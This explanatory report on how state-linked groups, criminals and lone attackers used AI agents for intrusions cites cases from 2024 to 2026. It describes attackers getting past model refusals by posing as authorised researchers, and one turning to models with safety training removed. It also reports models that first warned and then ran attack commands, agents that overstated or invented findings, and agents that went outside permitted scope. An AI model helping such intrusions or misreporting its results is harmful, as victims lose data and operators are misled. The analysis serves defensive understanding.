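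When a task is slightly too hard for the agent, someone has to notice that it is stuck and redirect it, which favours people who already know how to hack. This happened in the internal network that Yu and colleagues built, and again after the university competition, when the developers of the best agent returned to the five challenges it had failed. After a person gave it a few hints and some practical help, the agent solved two of them, enough to beat every human team. In one case, the helper had experience taking software apart and knew that the agent was wasting time trying to run a program it could have examined directly.

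The boundary between these two situations moves as models improve. Nearly everyone using a 2025 chatbot failed the harder RAND chains, including the technical participants, but a few months later completing them required no expertise. Results from November 2025 showing that AI multiplies skill may already be out of date for the same tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range when given only a one-sentence objective that a beginner could have written, although AISI's staff had set everything up and turned off the safeguards.

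The argument that AI lets unskilled people carry out attacks is therefore strongest for known flaws in systems that nobody is watching closely. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Known flaws account for many real break-ins, so such attacks are a large part of the problem.

AI agents can bring beginners to a level that used to require training, but beginners still don't catch up with experts, who can use the same agents on targets beyond a novice's reach and may adopt them sooner. At a 2026 contest for companies' security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had agent accounts, compared with 16 of the next 75, according to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. The company cautions that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. Good teams may have been the first to try them.

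### After the break-in

RAND's challenges ended when the participant completed the attack chain. A real attacker also has to avoid being caught and, usually, get something of value from the victim.

Staying hidden is probably the hardest part of an attack for a novice to judge, because they may not know what a security team would notice. RAND's targets had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include some. In Yu and colleagues' trial, 15 of the 20 testers with an agent went outside the part of the network they had permission to attack, compared with 2 of the 20 without. This hints at a problem for novice attackers, because an agent that strays onto unnecessary machines gives defenders more chances to spot it, and a beginner may not realise that it needs restraining.

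Novices also make mistakes outside the victim's network. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how researchers recovered more than 1,000 of one attacker's agent sessions from a server he had used. The agents had filled many gaps in his knowledge, but he still left "gaping holes in his work" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*).

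Attackers' methods for choosing targets can be crude. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, recalls the two criminals behind the 2016 breach of Uber, who had more than 100,000 working logins for various organisations' private code. They sorted the organisations by the popularity of their websites, and Uber ranked first. They had time to use only one other login before their arrest. AI agents could work through such a list much faster. A novice would still need some idea of which systems hold anything valuable, though a model could help with that too.

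Making money from an attack requires dealing with people. A stolen customer database earns nothing until the victim pays to keep it private or somebody else buys it. The thief has to judge what the data is worth, make a credible threat and collect the payment without revealing who they are. AI can write a convincing ransom note, but neither RAND nor Yu and colleagues tested whether it can enable a beginner to do the rest. Someone who only wants to impress their friends or cause damage, for example by deleting a company's files, can skip these steps.

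## What have state-linked hackers done with AI?

The evidence about state-linked hackers comes from AI companies that found them among their customers, security firms that found their servers, and police who traced the money they stole. Each sees only part of an operation.

A "state-linked" hacker can be an intelligence officer, a contractor, or someone whose choice of targets happens to suit a government. Attribution, or working out who is behind an attack, usually depends on the attackers' language and habits, the servers they use and what they steal. Attackers can fake some of these clues, and unrelated groups can share others, so attributions vary greatly in reliability.

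### Research and drafting in 2024

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most of their requests would have looked ordinary from any other user. The Russian group looked up satellite communications and radar technology. The North Korean group searched for defence experts and drafted text it could use in deceptive emails. Others translated technical papers or asked for help with short programs.

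OpenAI closed the groups' accounts. It judged that its models gave them only limited help with hacking beyond what ordinary tools already offered, and Microsoft had seen no significant attack that relied on the models it monitored. The groups had broken into networks for years without chatbots. At most, they now had a chatbot's help, and neither company reported that they had begun using one to carry out break-ins for them.

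### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to carry out break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, and calls it GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", the company's label for attackers who misuse AI.) Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning the accounts involved.

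The attackers went after about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks and other financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They had built an attack framework around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude mostly used free, well-known security-testing programs rather than custom malware. To get it to cooperate, the attackers lied about who they were and what the work was for.

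Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into the network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes. The attack was semi-autonomous, with much less human direction than in the criminal case Anthropic had reported that summer.

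Anthropic could confirm only a "handful" of successful intrusions, so most of the attempts appear to have failed. If a handful means four or five, the group got into roughly one target in seven. Nobody knows how many it would have got into without Claude. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, which suggests that it belonged to a larger organisation.

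Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Guru and colleagues later gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. The scale adds together how threatening the attacker is, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the attack did or could have done. A score of 100 means Anthropic considers the case extremely worrying, but it doesn't measure how well the attack worked.

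### What the critics doubted

Many security researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's claims about the campaign. Ars Technica reported that researchers questioned the 90% figure, and BleepingComputer also covered doubts about the claims. Both articles are among the 34 reports on the campaign collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263*.

Much of the criticism concerned missing evidence. Anthropic named no victims, though victims often have good reasons to stay anonymous. It also released none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that security companies normally publish so that others can search their own records for the same attacker. Outsiders therefore could not check the break-ins, Claude's share of the work or the link to China. *Anthropic says it 'disrupted' what it calls 'the first documented case'* (Smith, 2025) reported that the company had "high confidence"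 in its attribution, but Anthropic did not publish the grounds for that confidence. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations where appropriate and shared information with authorities and industry partners, so some people outside the company have presumably seen more than the public has.

Critics also objected that people had done more of the work than Anthropic's estimate implied. CyberScoop wrote in its headline that the campaign "still required a ton of human work". Anthropic based its estimate on the number, speed and pattern of the requests to Claude, which would not capture the time people spent building the framework or deciding whom to attack. The percentage of hands-on work done by AI is also a poor measure of how much it added to the attackers' abilities. A password-guessing program may make a million guesses for every decision its owner makes, but that doesn't mean it did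 nearly all the work of the break-in.

But a password-guessing program repeats the same step, whereas Claude used what it had found to choose what to try next, which used to require a skilled person. This objection therefore weakens the 80 to 90% figure more than it weakens the claim that Claude ran large parts of real intrusions.

Some people also doubted that attackers could get so much out of models that others found unreliable and quick to refuse. Later tests make this easier to believe. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released the month before it detected the campaign, solved nearly half of the university competition's challenges when it ran inside Claude Code. A model of that period could plausibly have done what Anthropic described, though the tests don't confirm the company's account.

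### A Russian-aligned operation

Ten months after its first disclosure, Anthropic described several more campaigns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It said that attackers of every kind it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. In all the hacking cases, the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Mythos and Fable models.

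The most extensive espionage case involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. It targeted government ministries, embassies, military and intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Otto (2026) wrote in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's wording is more cautious, because its count includes organisations that the group had only studied or included in its plans.

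The group still stole a great deal:

- It copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.
- It exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components.
- It took the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied the parts. This also revealed an unannounced product.
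- From a government technology authority in North Africa, it took more than 300,000 national identity records and registration data on over half a million companies.

The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which let it identify guests connected with Ukraine and try to infect their devices. It took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

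AI was involved at every stage. Claude helped build the group's tools, ran commands inside victims' networks, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. According to Anthropic, a person chose each target and otherwise mostly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions. Some scheduled jobs, such as copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran with no human involvement.

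The group also used AI agents to check whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. Normally, when a security company identifies a malicious program, it can protect all its customers at once, and the attackers have to spend time and money on a replacement. If agents can produce the replacement automatically, each discovery gives defenders less time. Anthropic says this advantage for attackers holds "at least in theory". It applies mainly to defences that recognise particular files. A company that watches for suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly exporting thousands of emails, should be less affected.

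Anthropic does not say outright that the Russian state ran the operation. It says that one operator spoke Russian, that the group's methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, and that its attribution fits public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard. American and British authorities identify Midnight Blizzard as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's wording is weaker than it was for GTG-1002, but outsiders have more to check, because the company published technical traces this time and Microsoft had separately described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July. The choice of victims also points strongly towards Russia, since few others would want both Ukrainian officials' messages and the designs of military drones.

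### The group in Changsha

GTG-10007 is harder to classify. Anthropic describes its members as Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking.

The group targeted roughly fifty organisations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare and finance, as well as several governments. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, and names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also got into a retail company's live systems and showed that it could change them.

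The framework used separate teams of AI agents to scout foreign governments' networks, study software for flaws, develop malware and attempt intrusions. A lead agent divided each job among many others running in parallel. The framework saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions so the agents could resume where they had stopped. Another thirteen agents ran unsupervised on a schedule, gathering public material such as American military contract notices and turning it into documents resembling intelligence reports.

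The search for new flaws is probably the most important part of the case. Anthropic says one automated process examined the devices that connect and protect company networks and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may not be real, because an AI model can report a flaw that is harmless or doesn't exist, and GTG-1002's operators received other kinds of false claims from theirs. But even three real zero-days in a month would be a lot for a group that included students.

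The evidence from another part of the project is firmer. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, the kind companies install to detect intruders, and confirmed them in its own laboratory. It also developed working exploits for several families of network devices, and separately tried to break into such devices belonging to government organisations in various countries. Anthropic does not say how many of those attempts succeeded or whether they relied on the new flaws.

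The company also doesn't claim that the Chinese government directed the group. It calls the operation espionage and says that the public material it gathered matched state intelligence priorities. But while the AI agents searched for targets around the world, the members did hands-on work only against victims inside China, which fits less well with state direction. They could have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or building experience for job applications, and the published evidence doesn't show which. The operation's sophistication doesn't show this either, because a small group with AI agents can now do work that once suggested a government's resources.

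### Evidence from the attackers' own servers

The evidence for all three of these cases comes from what Anthropic saw in its customers' accounts. Two investigations by Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' infrastructure, instead used files from the attackers' own servers, where the attackers had left folders open to the internet.

Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes the first, which the researchers found in June. One folder held 2,431 files, including stolen data, attack programs and notes in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. The attackers used a DeepSeek model to work out what to do, and Claude Code to run commands and keep the operation going from one session to the next, so an attack that uses Claude Code isn't always planned by a Claude model.

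The attackers broke into an Afghan government system that held citizens' complaints, and a Thai one that held government employees' names and national ID numbers. In Taiwan, they broke into a chemical company and a telecommunications manufacturer, and studied eight other organisations without breaking in. Hunt.io's summary lists Taiwan among the places where the attackers exploited government systems, but the Taiwanese victims it describes are all companies. In the United States, the attackers only scanned and prepared fake copies of two local government websites.

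The files include hundreds of the models' outputs alongside the stolen material, which shows that the AI was part of the operation. It is less clear who was responsible. Hunt.io considers the language, the servers in Hong Kong and the choice of targets consistent with attackers based in China, but it does not name a group. The attackers also went after payment and billing companies in Europe, Australia and Asia, so they may have wanted money as well as secrets.

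The second case shows why language is a weak basis for attributing an attack. Hunt.io described it in September in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). The operator's targets included Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, one of Taiwan's main political parties. But the most extensive break-in was at a district government in Beijing, which a hacker employed by the Chinese state would have little obvious reason to attack. The operator took 822 staff account records and some patients' health information from it. The other confirmed victims were a Chinese education platform and a university's campus-card system.

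This operator's framework could switch between Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The AI organised the work, while the break-ins relied on familiar material such as leaked passwords and published exploits. As in GTG-1002, the models' false claims caused problems. One agent wrongly reported that an attack had succeeded, and the framework saved this in its memory and passed it on to the other agents as fact. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the agents kept receiving tasks that assumed the attack had worked.

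### What Google has seen

Google develops the Gemini models and investigates break-ins for other companies, so it sees both attackers' requests and some of the damage. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that attackers still most often use AI as other people do, for research and for fixing technical problems. Microsoft and OpenAI described the same uses in 2024, and attackers have since added more ambitious ones.

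Groups linked to China have shown particular interest in finding software flaws. One asked Gemini to help look for weaknesses in router software. Another, APT27, used it to speed up work on a program that probably manages a network of relay devices used to hide where attacks come from. In both cases, people ran the project and used Gemini for help.

A third group, suspected to be Chinese, went further by using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. The agents recorded what they learned about the targets, chose which tool to use next and tested for vulnerabilities with little human oversight. Google does not report a break-in at either target. Google has also found AI-written code in malware that suspected Russian hackers sent to Ukrainian organisations. It has not attributed another case, known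 as exploit_agent, to any group.

These findings from Google, a competitor of Anthropic, support Anthropic's general account that state-linked groups are moving towards agents, but they don't confirm the particular campaigns Anthropic described. Google also says little about what the groups achieved, so its evidence shows what hackers are trying better than it shows how much AI helps them.

### North Korea and the Binance theft

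In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities. Some could barely program or write professional English without it. The salaries go to North Korea's government, which is under heavy sanctions, and the jobs can also provide access to the companies' systems.

APT45, a North Korean hacking group, has used AI for more conventional work. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed it sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google believes that managing so many exploits would have been impractical without AI. If so, this is uplift in scale, because APT45 already had people who could do the work but too few to do it thousands of times.

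The biggest theft attributed to North Korea is a less straightforward example. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the company's account. In June, an employee who worked on Binance's wallets, the software that holds and moves customers' currency, downloaded a program that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who else was on the team. In September, another engineer interviewed for a job at a fake company, met its supposed chief executive by video, and downloaded malicious code.

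On 20 October, the hackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later they began emptying the wallets. They took the first 233 million units of one currency in four minutes and were still moving money nearly four hours later. Binance says it has frozen about $2.85 billion and is repaying its customers.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the victim's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Those steps relied on a fake recruiter, malicious files, reused passwords and an employee account with too many permissions, all of which hackers were using long before chatbots. Cybore sells protection for video calls, so it benefits from attention to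 fake interviews, but the published sequence of events supports Segal's argument. It is unclear how much the internal AI tool helped the hackers. Companies often let such tools read files or run programs for employees, and someone who takes over an employee's computer may be able to use those permissions too.

The movement of the stolen money shows how easily people can mistake ordinary automation for AI. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reported that the analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder thought this was probably a program running under human supervision, not an AI agent. The people running it may not have been North Korean, since a researcher who follows the group said it quickly hands stolen money to Chinese launderers.

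The attribution to North Korea is the firmest in these cases. Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI says North Korea "was responsible" for the theft. The US Secret Service also blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor. The FBI published the addresses that held the stolen currency, so anyone can follow the money from there, although an address doesn't reveal who controls it. North Korea denies involvement.

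The FBI holds the same group responsible for stealing $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. If that is right, the hackers already knew how to deceive employees and empty a company's wallets, and AI may have made little difference to what they could do.

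## What have criminals and lone attackers done with AI?

Criminals and lone activists usually have fewer people and less training than state-linked hackers, so AI can help them more. Evidence from AI companies' records or the attackers' own servers shows what several of them used it for.

### Extortion of at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes one of the first detailed cases. A criminal used Claude Code to steal organisations' data, then threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic believes the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

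Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the attacker enter networks and collect passwords, and wrote malicious software that was harder to detect. It helped decide which data to copy, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted ransom notes that cited figures from those records. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

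RAND's experiments with beginners ended at the break-in, but this criminal also used Claude to plan how to make money afterwards. The plans listed several options for a victim, such as extorting the organisation, selling its data or threatening the individuals whose details were in it. Anthropic does not say whether anybody paid, so it is hard to tell how good the advice was.

The attacker probably wasn't a beginner. They gave Claude written instructions on their preferred methods and how to prioritise victims, which would be difficult for someone who had never broken into a network. They seem to have mainly gained labour, and Anthropic concludes that AI can let one person have the impact of a whole criminal team. The same report says that other people, with few technical skills, had used AI to develop ransomware.

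Anthropic banned the accounts, started building a filter for this kind of activity and shared technical evidence with other organisations.

### The Mexican government data

In February 2026, Bloomberg, citing the Israeli start-up Gambit Security, reported that a hacker had used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies (summarised in Gülen, 2026, *Hacker uses Claude to steal 150GB of Mexican government data*). Gambit published its full technical report in April, after giving the affected organisations more time to respond. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit concluded that one person ran the campaign between late December and mid-February, using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

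Claude at first warned the hacker about malicious intent, but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to the Bloomberg article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. The hacker had claimed to be doing authorised security research. SC Media reported that Claude found 20 security flaws for the hacker, and that the stolen material included nearly 195 million taxpayer records, civil registry files, voter lists and government employees' logins.

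This attacker seems to have known much less than the 2025 extortionist. Thomson Reuters describes a request in which he asked Claude to build a simple application for looking up taxpayers, but was vague about what kind of program he wanted. He then used Claude to develop another program that produced false tax certificates filled with real people's data. He couldn't forge the official digital seal, but the certificates would have fooled anyone who didn't check the seal.

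Mexico's tax authority and national electoral institute rejected the claim that the breach happened, according to SC Media, and Gülen reported that the state of Jalisco also denied it.

Anthropic investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts involved. It would have had little reason to do so if nobody had misused Claude, so its response supports that part of Gambit's account. But this doesn't show what data, if any, was taken from the government's computers. Having Mexican tax data wouldn't prove a new break-in either, because old stolen databases circulate widely among criminals. Gambit's stronger evidence is the material it recovered from the operation, which it says shows that AI was used throughout the attack.

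Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million figure must count records rather than individual victims, including duplicates, companies or people who have died. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* treats the breach as real despite the denials, but it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and adds no independent evidence.

### Attacks on many targets at once

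Around the same time, Amazon's threat researchers identified a Russian-speaking attacker who had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries (Mexico Business News, *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*). A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network, so someone who takes it over may be able to reach the computers behind it.

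Those figures measure how far the campaign reached, not how skilled the attacker was or how much AI contributed. Attackers have long used simple programs to try the same weakness on thousands of devices. Breaking into a firewall also doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker stole anything from the network behind it.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several prominent criminals had worked together to plan a mass attack using a zero-day exploit. Google had "high confidence" that they had used AI to help find the flaw and write the exploit. It was the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that Google believed AI had helped create.

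The flaw was in a popular program for managing computers through a web browser. It let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the second check that many services make after a password, such as asking for a code from the user's phone. The attacker still needed a valid username and password, so the exploit would have been useful mainly to someone with stolen logins.

Google based its conclusion partly on the style of the code, which contained long tutorial-style explanations, neatly organised help menus and an invented severity score for the flaw. Language models often add such explanations unprompted, while criminals rarely write them for their own attack tools.

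That is good evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google also points to the kind of mistake, an exception the developer had built in that contradicted the program's security check. Traditional scanning tools tend to miss such errors because the program runs normally, whereas a language model can compare what the code does with what the developer apparently intended. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that AI found the flaw.

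Google reported the flaw to the software's maker, which fixed it. Google says its intervention may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals also made errors in implementing the exploit, which probably interfered with its use. Google found no sign that they had used its Gemini model.

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

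ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and threatens to leak it. In its September 2026 account of misuse, Anthropic described several attackers it suspected of being affiliates. They had their own tools and ways of working, but shared the general approach of collecting stolen or carelessly exposed logins, using them to get into companies, and looking for customer data to sell or hold for ransom.

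One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. The affiliate also ran a shop for stolen payment cards, with a web address that imitated that of the French police. The operation was large and well automated, but the affiliate carelessly exposed some of their own servers and passwords.

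Another affiliate broke into a company that supplied online software to businesses and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. An access token is a digital pass that keeps someone logged in, so a thief who has one may be able to get into the account without the password. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work.

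The tokens came from a stored collection of login sessions, where a single theft could expose many organisations, so the agents didn't necessarily break into 40 companies in 34 hours. Anthropic does not say how many of the tokens the attacker later used.

In another break-in, the attacker started with one token stolen from a developer and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. Anthropic says the attackers in these cases often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to explore the systems, write programs and keep trying.

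The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. They also reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They said they could control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

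One affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into and extorted. Companies offer such rewards to researchers who report security flaws.

### A credential theft in under six hours

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published another case, which it had traced to a suspected profit-seeking criminal. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems. They then used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of agent instructions to build a system that scanned other organisations for weaknesses and collected thousands of their logins.

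SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that the agents managed the scanning, fixed errors and changed the traffic's source addresses, all without an operator. Because the system ran inside a victim's cloud, its traffic appeared to come from a legitimate organisation.

Google says the operation took less than six hours to plan, build and run, but the whole crime could have taken considerably longer. One passage in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* seems to include the original break-in in the six hours, while SiliconANGLE describes the break-in as an earlier step. The agents also followed instructions that the attacker had prepared in advance, and the six hours may not include the time spent writing them.

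Google also found an exposed server running another AI-based system called Recon. According to CyberInsider, it could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. Stolen logins quickly lose value when nobody knows which still work, so checking them is useful even to a criminal who never breaks into anything.

In the same September report, Google said it had not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit zero-days in real targets from start to finish without human help. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on the exploit_agent system later, in November.

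### The hacktivist

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking person used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The campaign lasted a month and used API keys stolen from other customers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had breached at least 14.

The attacker's agents got into a platform for managing political campaigns through an exposed search function and took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. Across the whole hacking campaign, the attacker stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including details of party donors and members and some children's school or university applications. The attacker also took a mailbox of 15,000 messages.

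The attacker used Claude to help with the break-ins as well as to sort data. With Claude, the attacker developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and built a practice system for testing the exploit. It worked against at least four victims. The attacker also tampered with one victim's backups, so that restoring the website would reinfect it.

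The attacker built a search engine for personal information from data they had stolen and data from older breaches. It held tens of millions of entries, including national health identification numbers. The attacker published it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

The search engine may be the most harmful part of the case. Much of the data had already leaked, but in separate files that were hard to search. Combining them made it easier to find a particular person's address, health number or political connections. Anthropic says one person built the platform, and considers the platform one of its clearest examples of AI-assisted programming used for a mass attack on privacy.

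Anthropic uses the case to argue that AI can turn low-level activists into advanced attackers. Anthropic may be right, but it doesn't establish what the attacker could do before using Claude. The attacker had built a custom tool for finding stolen API keys and managed several agents, which suggests at least some technical ability.

### Twelve agents and one operator in Taiwan

*BOSSAI*, published in November 2026 by the security company Acronis, describes a lone operator who aimed twelve AI agents at hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. Acronis found the operator's server, which held more than 90,000 files, including his command history, the agents' conversations and data from victims.

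The agents got into systems or collected data at about ten organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). They took records of emergency calls in seven Taipei districts, including times, case types and street-level locations. They also got into a dispatch-technology company's database and stole data from a Taiwanese lender and three Thai universities.

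The agents couldn't communicate with one another, so the operator copied one agent's output and pasted it into another by hand, although Acronis calls the system a "mesh" of agents working together. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* that some of the twelve were idle.

The leading commercial models helped build the system but repeatedly refused to attack anyone. The operator therefore used models with their safety training removed, which he ran on his own equipment. Acronis found these less effective and short of computing power. The models made frequent mistakes and produced more information than he could easily handle.

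He had also told the agents not to bother him, which left them free to make poor decisions. They skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their assignment. In another case, a scanning tool falsely reported a serious flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre.

It is unclear how much medical data he stole. The agents found a fire department platform that exposed 2018 patient data, including heart readings and ambulance video, without requiring a login. Acronis' summary says he took medical data, but The Hacker News points out that the detailed account of this platform says only that the records were exposed.

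Acronis has high confidence that the operator was one person in Hualien, Taiwan. It does not know his purpose but presumes that he wanted money. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reported that Taiwanese investigators had identified three people suspected of stealing ambulance data to sell to funeral homes, and had detained two of them. It is not clear whether any of the three is the operator Acronis described.

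### What the attackers gained in speed

The cloud cases give the best evidence of speed. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who used language models and went from a developer's computer to full control of a company's cloud in less than 72 hours. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate did something similar in about three hours. The victims and starting points differed, so the gap between these times doesn't measure how much faster AI became. An experienced human attacker might also have finished quickly in a poorly protected cloud.

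Speed matters partly because stolen logins stop working when companies notice the theft and cancel them. Suppose a criminal has 20 stolen login tokens, each for a different company, that will all expire in a week. If each company takes three days, the criminal can only get through two. If each takes three hours, the criminal can try all 20 in 60 hours and, without being any better at hacking, has ten times as many chances to steal something.

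It also leaves defenders less time. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", ITPro reported.

For attackers working alone, the larger gain may be the ability to pursue several victims at once. Anthropic found individual operators handling dozens of victims in parallel. But more attempts don't necessarily bring proportionally more success. The Taiwanese operator reached about ten of his hundreds of targets, while the hacktivist got inside a third of a much smaller group. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because a target may be an organisation that an agent only scanned or one that it spent days attacking. Still, access to Claude probably helped the hacktivist, while the Taiwanese operator had to use weaker models for the attacks themselves.

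### What they gained in knowledge

The Mexican case is better evidence that AI supplied knowledge the attacker lacked. If Gambit's account is correct, someone who struggled to describe a simple program exploited at least 20 flaws in government systems. The case of the low-skilled attacker who used Claude and Codex to breach 14 companies is similar evidence.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates already knew how to obtain logins and make money from stolen data, but they often didn't know each victim's systems well, and these may combine dozens of products in an unusual way. AI seems to have supplied that knowledge. An attacker would once have had to spend time learning how everything fitted together, or find someone who already knew. An agent can read the technical documentation and test its guesses while the attacker does something else.

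This makes it hard to divide attackers into novices and experts. A criminal can be an expert in extortion but know little about cloud computing, and AI may help most with the parts they don't understand.

How much AI helps an attacker still depends on the quality of the model, though. Someone with more experience might have recognised the Taiwanese operator's false findings sooner. A stronger model might have produced fewer of them, but the stronger models refused to carry out his attacks.

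### The weaknesses that needed no AI

Almost all these attackers benefited from ordinary security failures. The Taiwanese dispatch company had left a default password on its database. The hacktivist found political records through an exposed search function, and suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used logins that developers had left in apps. Even the criminals with an AI-made zero-day needed valid passwords before they could use it.

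Anthropic found that none of the cases in its September report depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The WordPress flaw was previously undocumented, but exploiting flaws in website software is an old technique. The most damaging attacks also did not always involve the most independent agents. According to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

Mandiant, the Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, reached a similar conclusion about 2025 in its *M-Trends 2026* report. According to Google Cloud's summary, the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures, and Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Most of the cases described here happened later, but their victims often had the same weaknesses.

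Basic precautions would have stopped or limited many of these attacks. Changing the default password would have blocked the agents' route into the dispatch company's database. Removing access keys from published apps would have left the French-speaking affiliate with fewer ways into companies.

But without AI, criminals might have left many of these weaknesses unexploited, because they had little reason to spend hours on a victim who looked unlikely to pay. An agent can check hundreds of organisations while its owner sleeps, so criminals may now try a small clinic with a default password even if it doesn't look like a valuable target.

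## Has AI carried out a real attack with no person directing it?

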